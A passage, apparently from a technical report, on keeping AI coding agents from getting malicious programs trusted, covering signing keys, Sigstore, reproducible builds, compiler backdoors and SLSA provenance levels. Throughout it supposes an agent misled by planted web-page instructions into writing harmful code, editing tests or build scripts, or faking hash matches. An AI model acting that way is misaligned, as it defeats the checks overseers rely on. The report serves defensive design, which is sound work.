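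A valid signature then shows that a request met the service's conditions. Its value depends on whether the agent could have met them alone:

| Condition | Could the agent meet it alone? |
|---|---|
| The request comes from the developer's account | Yes, if the agent uses that account |
| The tests pass | Yes, if the agent can edit the tests |
| A malware scan finds nothing | Often, because new code may not match any known malware |
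| A second person approves the request | No, unless the agent can use that person's account |
| The build platform built the file from reviewed source | No, unless the agent can change the reviewed source or the build settings |

The first three conditions are still useful because they catch mistakes and some attacks. But a service with only those conditions would sign almost anything a capable agent sent it, even though the agent never accessed the key.

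The service's log makes misuse easier to spot. If the company releases the invoice reader twice a week, a third signature in one week should raise an alarm. Cooper and colleagues recommend protecting the log so that someone who breaks into the service can't overwrite earlier entries.

### Certificates for a single build job

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys altogether. When an automated job on a build platform finishes a program, signing works like this:

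1. The job gets a token from the build platform that identifies the job.
2. Sigstore's signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the job's identity.
4. The tool signs the program and discards the private key.
5. The program's hash, signature and certificate go into Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

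This leaves no private key to steal later, but an attacker can still steal the token or take over the account behind it. Sigstore's *Security Model* explains that Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity.

People can also sign with an email account, so a rule that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would approve software from almost anyone. The rule has to specify the expected identity. For a job on GitHub, this can include the project, the branch and the workflow file that lists the job's steps. If the agent can edit that file on that branch, it can make the job download any program and sign it. The certificate would look the same as usual because it identifies the job but doesn't record what the job did. A signed build record is meant to provide that information.

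Fulcio has to publish every certificate it issues in a public log, and Sigstore's tools must reject any certificate that isn't there. A thief who uses a stolen identity therefore leaves a public trace. Somebody has to look for it, though, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* tells users to monitor the logs for use of their identities. A company could compare the log with its build platform's list of jobs, which would expose a token used outside its job but not an agent that had altered a genuine job.

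Santa's signature rules match Apple's signatures, not Sigstore's. A company would normally check Sigstore signatures when it downloads or deploys software, not each time a program starts.

### Signatures that identify nobody

Macs with Apple's own processors, known as Apple silicon, won't run a program without a signature. This isn't a strict allowlist, because the signature doesn't have to identify anyone. Apple's release notes for macOS 11, quoted in *Apple Silicon Macs to Require Signed Code*, say that a "simple ad-hoc signature issued locally is sufficient". Apple's linker automatically adds this kind of signature, which contains hashes of the program but no certificate.

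In *Automatic code signing*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user built a copy of Python that Apple's signing tool listed as "adhoc,linker-signed", although the user didn't remember signing anything.

On such a Mac, all 40 builds of the invoice reader would have valid signatures. Malware compiled with the same tools would also have a valid signature, even if the attacker compiled it on another machine. In a discussion among Go developers, one participant confirmed that a program with an ad hoc signature runs on any machine.

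The signing requirement lets macOS detect a file that has changed since someone signed it, but whoever changes the file can add a new ad hoc signature.

Apple has a separate check, Gatekeeper, for software that people download from the internet. *Mac*, a bug report on git.urbach.dev about a compiler, points out that programs with only an ad hoc signature can't pass this check because they carry no valid identity. A program that the agent compiles and runs on the same Mac doesn't normally go through Gatekeeper.

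An audit could therefore find that every program on an agent's Mac has a valid signature without showing who approved any of them. An allowlist rule should name the signers it accepts, because a rule that requires only a valid signature would approve everything the linker writes, much as a compiler rule would, and everything an attacker signs.

### Labels for AI-written code

Coding agents often add a "Co-authored-by" line with their own name to commit messages. The line is ordinary text, so anyone can type it, delete it or name a different tool. A developer can sign the commit cryptographically to protect the message from later changes, but the signature shows only that the developer vouched for the text, not that the line is true.

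The Linux kernel project tried to make such labels compulsory. Its *AI Coding Assistants* policy, as released with Linux 7.0, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming the model gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. The project adopted the shorter form, but the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement in October.

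Few contributors had followed the rule. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the line. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. Maintainers couldn't do much about it. The kernel developer Vlastimil Babka pointed out, in a message quoted in Stoakes' *simplify attribution* (2026), that people could simply deny having used AI.

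Labels could still be useful after an incident. In an earlier debate that LWN reported, a developer who had first opposed labels conceded that they would help find every patch a particular tool had created. But if half of the kernel's changes had AI help, a search for the label would have found only about a fifth of those AI-assisted changes.

The Linux kernel project no longer asks for the label, but its current policy still prohibits AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line. Contributors use that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. According to the policy, only humans can legally certify this, and the human submitter is responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) adds that the project's separate guidance on generated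 content would stay in place.

A "Signed-off-by" line is plain text, not a cryptographic signature, so an agent could type one. The line gives the project a person to hold responsible, but an allowlist can't use it to verify who wrote or approved the code.

### Should an agent have its own signing identity?

If an agent signs with the developer's key, nobody can tell from the signature which of them built a program. Giving the agent its own certificate fixes this and lets an administrator accept the developer's programs on machines that block the agent's. The administrator can also revoke the agent's certificate without stopping the developer's work.

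Investigators could also search for the agent's certificate to find every copy of a malicious program that the agent had signed. A search by hash can miss copies that the agent compiled on different machines.

The main objection is that a signer's identity is useful for approving software only if it helps predict how the signer will behave. A software company has staff, procedures and a reputation that carry over from one release to the next. An agent may write a good program and, later the same day, after reading a web page with planted instructions, write a malicious one that carries the same signature.

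Giving an agent its own signing identity can also make it less clear who is responsible for a program. If the signature names only the agent, colleagues may assume that someone else has checked the program. The kernel project avoids this problem by requiring a human submitter.

An agent should probably have its own signing identity, as long as administrators use that identity mainly to restrict where the agent's programs run. The certificate should name the person responsible for the agent. A new certificate for each session would also let investigators tell one session's builds from another's. None of this works if the agent can also use the developer's key, because it could then sign its programs as the developer.

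### Three keys for the invoice reader

A company could put this into practice with three keys:

| | Experiment key | Internal test key | Production key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it signs | Every local build | Builds for colleagues to try | Release builds |
| Who can use it | The agent, at any time | The developer, with a fingerprint | The signing service, after two people approve |
| Where the private key is | On the agent's machine | In the developer's hardware security key | In the service's hardware security module |
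| Does the agent's machine accept it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do test machines accept it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do production servers accept it? | No | No | Yes |

Each key should have its own root. Cooper and colleagues recommend that development keys not share a root with production keys. *Best Practices for Code Signing certificates*, from the certificate company Entrust, explains that a separate root helps ensure that only the intended test environment trusts the test certificates. With a shared root, one carelessly written rule on a production server could approve all three kinds of build.

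During the hour's work on the invoice reader, the agent signs 40 builds with the experiment key without prompting anyone for approval. The developer picks the last build for colleagues to try and approves it with a fingerprint. Once the colleagues are satisfied, the build platform produces a release build and two people approve it, so the whole process takes three human decisions instead of 40.

If planted instructions lead the agent to build a malicious program, it can run on the agent's machine, but the test machines and production servers will block it. The agent can also use the experiment key to sign a malicious program it downloaded, which a compiler rule for the linker would normally have blocked. The experiment key protects the agent's own machine less than that rule does, but it labels the agent's builds wherever they end up.

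The arrangement fails if the agent can change which roots a machine trusts. An agent with administrator rights on a test machine might add the experiment root to get a build to start. Cooper and colleagues advise allowing changes to trusted roots only through a well-defined, authorized process. The agent should not be able to use that process.

Cooper and colleagues suggest including the version number in the signed data and having each machine accept only updates newer than the installed version, so that no one can replace a release with an older, vulnerable one.

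The consequences of losing a key would also differ greatly among the three. If each agent's machine has its own experiment key, a stolen one is useful only on that machine, and the company can replace it without saving any of the old builds. If the internal test key is stolen, every test machine has to stop trusting the old certificate, and the developer has to re-sign any builds that colleagues still need.

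Having the production key stolen is much worse, because the attacker could sign programs that every production server would accept. The company could limit the disruption by having an independent service add a signed time stamp to each release. Servers that check the time stamps could keep running releases from before the theft and reject anything signed afterward. Without time stamps, the company would have to stop trusting all releases signed with that key and sign the good ones again with a new key.

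## Rebuilding from source to check a binary

The two people who approve the invoice reader's release can read its source code, but the production servers run the compiled program. If someone tampered with the program during compilation, reading the source wouldn't reveal it. One way to check is to compile the same source again on another machine and compare the hashes of the two compiled programs.

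The comparison is useful only if rebuilding the same source produces exactly the same file, which ordinary builds often fail to do. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy.

### Making two builds identical

The team first has to pin the source code commit and the version of every package and tool that goes into the build. Even a small version difference can change the output. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild a Python package whose maintainers had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python into C. The project hadn't pinned the Cython version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C files.

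Even with the same inputs, a build can pick up details of the machine it runs on. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, list the common sources of variation, which have fairly standard remedies:

| What varies | How it gets into the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The program or archive records when the build ran | Give the tools a fixed time |
| Folder | The compiler records the full path of each source file | Use the same folder everywhere, or remove the paths |
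| File order | Different disks list the same files in a different order | Sort the files first |
| Archive details | The archive records who owned each file | Set fixed values |
| Random values | The compiler makes up random names | Fix the starting number for the random generator |
| Uninitialized memory | A tool reads memory before putting anything in it | Fix the bug in the tool |

Many build tools take the time from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of the computer's clock. A team can set it to the commit time so that a rebuild next month records the same date.

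Levsen's slide of common causes of unreproducible builds lists timestamps six times, but *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale* (2025), a study of the Nix package collection, attributes only about 15% of failures to embedded build dates. To find the other causes, developers use diffoscope, which shows where two files differ, and disorderfs, which makes the file system behave unpredictably to expose hidden problems.

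Signatures need separate treatment because signing usually involves a random number, and making that number predictable can leak the private key (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, *Attestable Builds*, 2025). The invoice reader's team can avoid this risk by comparing the unsigned programs and signing only after they match.

### How independent rebuilders compare hashes

Debian, a Linux distribution, publishes a record of the build environment alongside each package. Levsen describes a service that uses these records to check what Debian distributes:

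1. The rebuilder downloads a package and its build record.
2. It installs the tools and libraries listed in the record, in the same versions.
3. It builds the package from source.
4. It compares the result with the package that Debian distributes.

Anyone can run a rebuilder, and five or six exist for Debian. A single rebuilder would only give users another machine to trust. Levsen, who presented the service at a Debian conference, asked the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me?"

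With several rebuilders, an attacker has to compromise the original build machine and every rebuilder whose result counts. This is much harder if different people run them. One stolen password could compromise two rebuilders in the same cloud account. But Hugenroth and colleagues warn that even rebuilders with separate operators might still share a weakness, such as the same compromised processor firmware.

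A company could have its signing service wait for matching hashes from two rebuilders before it uses the production key. The coding agent should have no access to either rebuilder.

### Four cases for software an agent wrote

Suppose the rebuilders are honest and the build is reproducible. Either the source or the original build could still contain something harmful:

| Source code | Original build | Do the hashes match? | What happens |
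|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Yes | The good program passes |
| Honest | Altered | No | The rebuild exposes the alteration |
| Altered | Honest | Yes | The harmful program passes |
| Altered | Altered | No | The rebuild exposes the altered build, but a clean build would still contain the harmful source |

The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds belongs in the second row. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the attackers added code on the company's build server and left the source repository unchanged. A rebuild from the repository would have given a different hash.

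For the third row, suppose planted instructions lead the agent to add a few lines that send every invoice to a stranger. Each rebuilder compiles those lines and gets the same hash, so adding more rebuilders wouldn't help.

Whether tampering counts as part of the source or part of the build depends on where the rebuilders start. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, the attacker put a malicious file in the source archive given to packagers but not in the project's repository. The compromised binary would have matched a rebuild from the archive but not one from the repository.

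Rebuilders should start from the exact commit that the reviewers approved. They should identify it by its hash because someone can later move a version tag to a different commit, as Dietrich and White (2026) point out in *No Snake Oil*.

Build scripts need review too. If the agent changes a script so that it unpacks a finished program stored in the project, every rebuilder will unpack the same program and the hashes will match.

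Because the agent writes the source, it can satisfy a rule that requires only matching hashes on its own. Rebuilding is still worth doing because it lets a reviewer check the source code instead of the binary, which hardly anyone can read. A match extends a review of the source to the compiled program, but if nobody has reviewed the source, the match shows only that the program came from what the agent wrote.

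### When the compiler itself is compromised

Rebuilders normally have to use the same compiler version, because a different one would produce different bytes. A compromised compiler could therefore insert the same malicious code into every rebuild, and the binaries would still match.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this attack famous in a 1984 lecture. An attacker alters the compiler's program file but leaves its source code clean. The altered compiler adds a back door when it compiles certain programs, and it adds the same malicious behavior to the new compiler when it compiles its own source code. Someone could read every line of the compiler's source, rebuild it, and still get a compromised compiler.

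According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson used the "trusting trust" attack to log in to a victim's system with full privileges and no password. The victim didn't notice even after examining the compiled programs, because the compiler had also tampered with the tool used to examine them. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (ACSAC 2005) notes that Karger and Schell had published the idea in 1974.

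David Wheeler's reply was to check the suspect compiler with a second one. The method, called diverse double-compiling, also needs the source code of the suspect compiler's parent, meaning the compiler that built it:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the parent's source code. This gives a new copy of the parent.
2. Use that new copy to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

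If c(s, X) stands for the program that compiler X produces from source s, the test is whether:

suspect compiler = c(suspect's source, c(parent's source, second compiler))

A different compiler produced the new copy of the parent, so its machine code will usually differ from the original parent's. But both come from the same source code, so they should behave the same way and produce identical files in step 2. If the suspect compiler contains a back door that isn't in its source, the comparison in step 3 fails.

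*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that the parent compiler must be deterministic, giving the same output each time for the same input. The second compiler can be nondeterministic or slow, and even malicious if its malicious behavior doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers to escape detection, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

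If a compiler passes the test, people can judge it by reading its source code instead of its machine code, but it may still be unsafe. Wheeler gives the example of a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. The test would not typically detect such calls.

One successful test covers every build that uses the same copy of the compiler, so a company wouldn't need to repeat the test for each release of the invoice reader. It is more urgent to make sure the agent can't replace the compiler on the build platform or the rebuilders.

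### How much software is reproducible today

Debian has some of the best results. The table shows recent measurements, which use different standards and so aren't a strict ranking:

| Software | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary 64-bit PCs | May 2026 | Rebuild in the recorded environment and compare with the distributed package | 97.2% identical |
| The same release | Mid-2026 | Build under deliberately varied conditions | 95.4% identical |
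| Nix packages | 2017–2023 | Rebuild old versions of the collection | 69% to 91% identical |
| Popular Python releases without compiled parts | May 2026 | Rebuild with Google's OSS Rebuild | 10.8% identical, counting failed rebuilds |

The second row comes from the Reproducible Builds project, which varies the build conditions to find problems that a faithful copy of the original environment would hide.

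In May, Debian began to enforce reproducibility. Its software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is a new package that can't be reproduced or an existing one that has stopped being reproducible (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Maintainers can ask for an exception.

Public package registries do much worse, mainly because they don't record enough about how maintainers built each package. Solarin and colleagues studied 34,005 packages from the registries for Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Their system tried to work out each package's source commit and build instructions, then built the package twice. It counted a package as verified if the rebuild matched the published one, ignoring differences in archive details and in certain data that doesn't affect how the package runs.

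Among packages with no signed build record, the system verified about 65% for Rust, 56% for Ruby, 32% for Python and 27% for JavaScript, with failed rebuilds included in the totals. When the system built packages twice, the two builds were identical for at least 93% of packages in every registry. The builds were mostly deterministic, but the researchers often couldn't tell what the maintainers had built or how.

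A company that rebuilds its own software already has that information, so it should be able to do better. It may still struggle to verify compiled code, which Solarin and colleagues found much harder than verifying pure Python, but Debian's results suggest that enough work can solve this problem.

*Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) announced Google's OSS Rebuild, which infers how to build popular open-source packages, rebuilds them, and publishes a signed record when the result matches the published package. Solarin and colleagues tested it on 600 packages, half of them outside the set it supports. It verified 26% of them, while their own system verified 55%. In Dietrich and White's study, OSS Rebuild produced a package for 5,908 of 10,449 Python releases, but only 1,131 were identical to the published file.

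Most of the differences Dietrich and White found were in descriptive files, which record details such as the build tool's version. They wrote a program that removes harmless differences before comparing builds. It accepted 78.9% of the OSS Rebuild results built from matching source code.

A looser comparison can miss malicious changes if it ignores too much. For example, a tool that skipped the list of dependencies would have missed the dependency that the axios attacker added. Dietrich and White's program standardizes the format of that list but still compares its contents.

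Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tested 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible when F-Droid, an open-source app store, published them. According to a summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), 83% could still be rebuilt, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical to the originals, so about 78% of the versions tested were still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed rebuilds. A company that may need to check an old release should keep copies of the packages and tools used to build it.

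### Language models that repair builds

Making a package reproducible involves a lot of tedious investigation, which seems well suited to a coding agent. Solarin and colleagues first investigated 48 mismatches by hand, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. They then gave a coding agent 134 more. For each one, the agent had to propose a cause, correct it in the rebuild environment, and check whether the rebuilt package came closer to the published one. A second agent reviewed each answer.

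The researchers found 185 causes this way. The most common were different tool versions, automated changes to the source before publication, and files generated by steps the rebuild left out. The corrections were meant to test each diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many packages an agent could permanently repair.

Suozzo reports that Google's early experiments with language models also worked on complex builds, because the models could use instructions that maintainers had written for people. *EvidenT* (2026) used models to repair packages that failed to build, and fixed 39 of 83 for ordinary PC processors and 118 of 219 for RISC-V, a newer processor design. These figures are only indirect evidence, because a package that builds successfully may still not be reproducible.

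An agent that can see the published file could also make the hashes match by copying the file into the build. A person should review the agent's repairs, and the final rebuild should run on a machine that doesn't have the published file.

### Builds attested by secure hardware

If a team can't make its builds identical, it can run them inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that protects code from the rest of the machine. The processor can sign a statement about what it loaded there. In the system that Hugenroth and colleagues built, this works as follows:

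1. The protected environment starts from a public machine image, and the hardware records the image's hash.
2. The image downloads the source code and records its hash before the build begins.
3. The build runs in a sandbox inside the protected environment.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the image, the source and the finished program.
5. Anyone who receives the program can check the signature and the three hashes without rebuilding anything.

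The sandbox in step 3 is necessary because the hardware checks the image only at startup. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could tamper with the software that records the hashes.

The system built large projects such as the Clang compiler without changes to their source code. It added 42 seconds at startup and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox.

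Users then have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Arko and Asad (2026) describe a similar system in *Kettle*. They exclude attacks by someone who physically tampers with the processor or memory. They also trust the source "for identity, not intent", so altered source passes, just as it does in a rebuild.

Reproducibility remains important for one file, the machine image. Its hash is useful only if someone can connect it to source code that people have read. Kettle's image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and learn what hash to expect. That seems unusual. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments of all kinds and could reproduce only ten. Most hadn't published the source code, something to compare a rebuild with, or both. Only one of 12 developers they interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

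A company can also combine the two methods by running a reproducible build on secure hardware from each of two manufacturers. If the hashes match, the result is reliable as long as at least one manufacturer's hardware is sound.

### The cost of rebuilding everything

According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), a rebuild needs about as much computing power as the original build. Rebuilding an agent's local builds may need much more, because when the agent changes one function, the compiler can usually reuse the pieces that haven't changed, but an independent rebuilder should compile everything from scratch.

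Suppose a full build of the invoice reader takes five minutes and the company uses two rebuilders. Checking 40 local builds would take 400 minutes of machine time for each hour the agent worked. If the agent had to wait for each check before running its program, the hour's work would take over four hours. Checking two releases a week would take only 20 minutes of machine time.

Five minutes may be too high an estimate for a small program, but even simple packages take some time to rebuild. Dietrich and White's experiment, which used only packages without compiled parts, made about 20,900 rebuild attempts in roughly 24 days, or about 100 seconds each. It also produced about 1.8 terabytes of data.

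People's time would probably cost more. If 1% of untampered builds failed to match, an agent working 40 hours a week would cause 16 false alarms each week. Investigating them would take 8 to 16 hours, based on the 30 to 60 minutes that Solarin and colleagues spent on each mismatch. Two releases a week would cause about one false alarm a year.

Checking local builds would also do little for the company. Nobody has reviewed their source, so a match would show only that the agent's program came from the agent's code. The check could expose a downloaded program that the agent had passed off as its own build, but a compiler rule for the linker blocks most of those with far less effort.

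Waiting five minutes for the rebuilders is a small delay for a release build, since two people have already reviewed the source and the program may run on production servers for months.

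## Provenance attestations and what they can vouch for

Rebuilding a program shows where it came from, but it repeats the build. A company can avoid the extra work by having its build platform (the service that runs its release builds) sign a provenance attestation, a record of the source, builder and settings that produced the program.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that defines a format for provenance attestations and grades how well a build platform protects them.

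### An attestation for the invoice reader

Suppose the company's build platform compiles version 2.4 of the invoice reader. With invented values and some fields left out, the attestation might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | invoice-reader 2.4, hash 9c41… | The finished program |
| Builder | The company's release platform | The service that ran the build |
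| Build type | Standard release build | The template the platform followed |
| External parameters | Project: invoice-reader; branch: main; target: Linux | The choices made by whoever started the build |
| Resolved dependencies | Source commit 5e0b…; date-parser 3.1, hash 77ad… | The exact source and packages used |
| Run details | Build 8812, 14:02 to 14:07 | Where to look in the platform's logs |
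| Signature | Made with the platform's key | Covers all the other fields |

The source appears twice because a branch such as main changes as people add commits. The platform records the branch as a parameter, then looks up its current commit and records the hash.

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, since anyone who can start a build can set them. The platform may also record internal parameters, which it sets itself. Nobody needs to check those, because anyone who accepts the attestation already trusts the platform.

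The list of dependencies may be incomplete, even at SLSA's highest Build level. If a build script downloads a second script, and that script downloads an archive, the list should include both the second script and the archive, but SLSA requires only a best effort to list them.

No standard field records whether a person or an agent wrote the source. A platform can add its own fields, but SLSA advises that deleting one should never turn a refusal into an approval. A field for "a person reviewed this" follows that advice if programs without it are refused. A field for "an agent wrote this" doesn't if it is used to block programs, because omitting it would get the program approved.

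### Checking an attestation

An attestation protects a machine only if something checks it. The SLSA specification recommends roughly these steps:

1. Check the signature against the keys of the platforms the company trusts.
2. Compute the program's hash and compare it with the subject.
3. Look up the builder in the company's own list to see which SLSA level it is trusted up to.
4. Compare the build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject any unfamiliar parameter.

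The level comes from the company's list, so a company can trust a builder less than the builder's operator would like. In one of SLSA's examples, a builder claims level 3, but the verifier trusts it only up to level 2.

This makes the allowlist a list of builders rather than programs. People examine a few build platforms closely, and software checks everything those platforms produce. The manual work doesn't grow with the number of programs, which suits a company whose agents write many of them.

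Different fields catch different problems:

| Problem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the program after the build | Its hash doesn't match the subject |
| The agent builds the program on its own machine | The builder isn't on the company's list |
| The platform builds a branch nobody has reviewed | The branch isn't main |
| Someone adds a setting that turns off a security check | The parameter is unfamiliar |
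| A build script downloads a harmful file | Possibly the dependencies, if the list is complete and somebody checks it |
| The reviewed source contains harmful code | Nothing in the attestation |

A verifier that checked only the signature and the hash would accept the program from the unreviewed branch, because the platform signed an accurate record of building it.

### Build levels 0 to 3

SLSA's *Build* levels describe how hard it is to forge the record or tamper with the build:

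| Level | What it requires | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the program was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds and protects the signing key | Tampering during the build |

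SLSA level 0 is meant for development and test builds that run on the machine that made them, such as unit tests. Most of a coding agent's builds are of this kind. An agent making 40 builds an hour would make 1,600 local builds in a 40-hour week. If the company released the invoice reader twice that week, only about one build in 800 would need an attestation. Provenance therefore does little for the allowlist on the agent's own machine, but it is more useful for deciding which programs other machines should accept.

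At SLSA level 1, anyone can easily forge the provenance record. At level 2, forging it requires a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy. According to SLSA, this should deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could be fired. The deterrent is weaker with agents, because an agent following planted instructions has no job to lose and the person who planted them may be hard to find.

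SLSA recommends level 3 for most software releases, but many teams haven't reached it. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, observes that most teams mean level 2 when they say "SLSA".

### What level 3 keeps apart

SLSA requires a level 2 platform to have some protection against users tampering with the record, but sets no minimum strength for that protection. Level 3 has more specific requirements, starting with the rule that the steps of a build must have no access to the signing key. Each build must start in a fresh environment, and builds that run at the same time must not affect each other. A build must also be unable to put false entries in another build's cache, the store of earlier downloads and results that a platform reuses.

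These rules matter when an agent's test builds run on the same platform as releases. Planted instructions could lead the agent to write a malicious test. If that test could reach the signing key, it could sign a false record for any program. If the builds shared a cache, the test could replace the cached copy of date-parser with a malicious one. The next release would then include the malicious copy, even though reviewers had approved a clean commit and the attestation correctly listed it. A level 3 platform blocks both attacks.

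Level 3 still lets the build steps report the hash of the finished program. This gives an attacker little extra power, since a build can always copy a file from its input to its output. But if the agent's build script unpacks a prebuilt malicious program, the platform will sign an accurate record of that build, and anyone who repeated the build would get a matching hash.

SLSA describes level 3 as ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely. Level 3 doesn't stop a build from doing something risky and doesn't cover a malicious insider who controls the platform. An agent with administrator access to the platform would be in the same position as that insider.

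### Who runs the build

The company could let the agent build the invoice reader and sign its own attestation, or have the agent submit source code to a separate build platform:

| | The agent builds and signs | The agent submits source to a level 3 platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record? | The agent | The platform |
| Could the agent list a commit it didn't build? | Yes | No |
| Could it hide a parameter? | Yes | No |
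| Could it get harmful source code built? | Yes | Yes |
| Highest possible Build level | 1 | 3 |

Like every other rule, an attestation rule must require something the agent can't produce itself, so an attestation that the agent signs isn't sufficient. It may still help with debugging, since an honest agent's record shows which commit it used.

On a separate platform, the agent is one user among many. It may control the source, the build scripts and some of the parameters, but it can't misreport them. A company can then refuse any build that didn't come from a reviewed commit.

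The company also has to protect the platform's instructions. To reach level 3 on GitHub, developers have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and trust whoever controls it. The company should keep that workflow in a repository the agent can't change.

### Proposals to treat agents as builders

In 2026, several people proposed ways to make an agent's own records stronger evidence. The vendor ScopeBlind asked the SLSA project to recognize agent hosts, the software that agents run in, as build platforms. Its tool signs a receipt for every action the agent requests, including those that a policy refuses. Each receipt contains the hash of the previous one, so a verifier can detect a deleted or inserted step. ScopeBlind says these receipts can already meet SLSA levels 1 and 2, and that keeping the key in a secure chip would bring them to level 3. No current registry of builders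 includes an agent host running ScopeBlind's tool, so the company suggested either registering such hosts or adding a "governed agent" builder type to the standard.

The level 1 claim seems reasonable. Level 2 requires a hosted platform, not an individual's workstation, so an agent on a developer's laptop wouldn't qualify. A secure chip would stop anyone from copying the key, but level 3 also requires builds to be isolated from one another, which the chip wouldn't do. A receipt for "npm run build" also reveals little about the programs the command started.

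In *Proposal*, another contributor, razashariff, suggested levels for agents themselves, from an agent of unknown origin at level 0 to one whose code, tools, model and settings all have level 3 provenance. These levels would help a company check that nobody had tampered with its agent. They wouldn't show whether the agent's output was safe, because an untampered agent can still follow planted instructions. The SLSA project's board marks the proposal "Done", but the proposal has no milestone or linked change, and SLSA 1.2 contains no agent levels.

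A related draft defines an attestation for commits that agents make. It records the agent's model, tools and sandbox policy, and the network connections, files and processes that a recorder in the kernel observed. *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern* (tomjwxf, April 2026) proposed linking the attestation to receipts from a separate supervisor. The supervisor checks each of the agent's requests and signs the result with a key the agent can't access. The attestation refers to the receipts only by hash and location, so the builder doesn't have to vouch for events that only the supervisor observed.

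The draft's maintainer included this idea in version 0.3, but the draft is not part of the SLSA standard. The idea looks more promising than having agents sign their own builds, because the signer is separate from the agent. After an incident, the records could show which servers the agent had contacted before writing a harmful change.

Other groups are working on similar records. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole agent sessions. TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration of OpenFab, a tool that keeps the agent's operating instructions in a versioned file next to the software, so reviewers can see changes to the instructions as well as the code.

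### The Source Track

A build attestation traces a program back to a commit but doesn't show how the commit came about. SLSA 1.2 added a separate set of levels for this, the Source Track:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control |
| 2 | The system preserves the full history and records who made each change and how |
| 3 | The system continuously enforces the organization's own rules, such as requiring tests to pass |
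| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

Level 4 requires two trusted people, who can be the person who submitted the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA's *Source* requirements define a trusted person as a human, so an agent can't be either of them. If the agent submits a change under its own identity, two people have to review it.

If the agent uses the developer's account, the system records the developer as the submitter, and one other reviewer is enough. The developer may never have read the code, which would make the reviewer the only person who has. An agent should therefore have its own account as well as its own signing identity.

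SLSA also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, from the usual review before merging changes, provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent might literally meet that condition, because a web page with planted instructions doesn't change the agent's own code. But the page can change what the agent writes, so a general exception for the agent would defeat the purpose of the review.

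The two people must approve the final version. If the agent changes the code after a reviewer asks for a correction, both have to review it again. Reviewers may be tempted to skip this when an agent sends its fifth revision in an hour, so the system should cancel earlier approvals automatically.

None of this guarantees a careful review. An earlier SLSA draft, *Source integrity threats*, excluded from the standard's scope both reviewers who approve changes without reading them and malicious code that looks harmless enough to fool a reviewer. The draft described the two trusted people as a proxy for the software producer's intent. That proxy becomes less reliable if agents submit more code than the reviewers have time to read.

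### The TanStack compromise

On May 11, 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes libraries for web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the malware appeared designed to steal credentials and that one of the packages had more than 12 million downloads a week.

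Every malicious version had a valid provenance attestation. The SLSA project's account gives three main steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change from outside the project, and a misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own access.
2. That code put malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow loaded the cache, the malicious code took the token that identified the job and used it to publish the packages.

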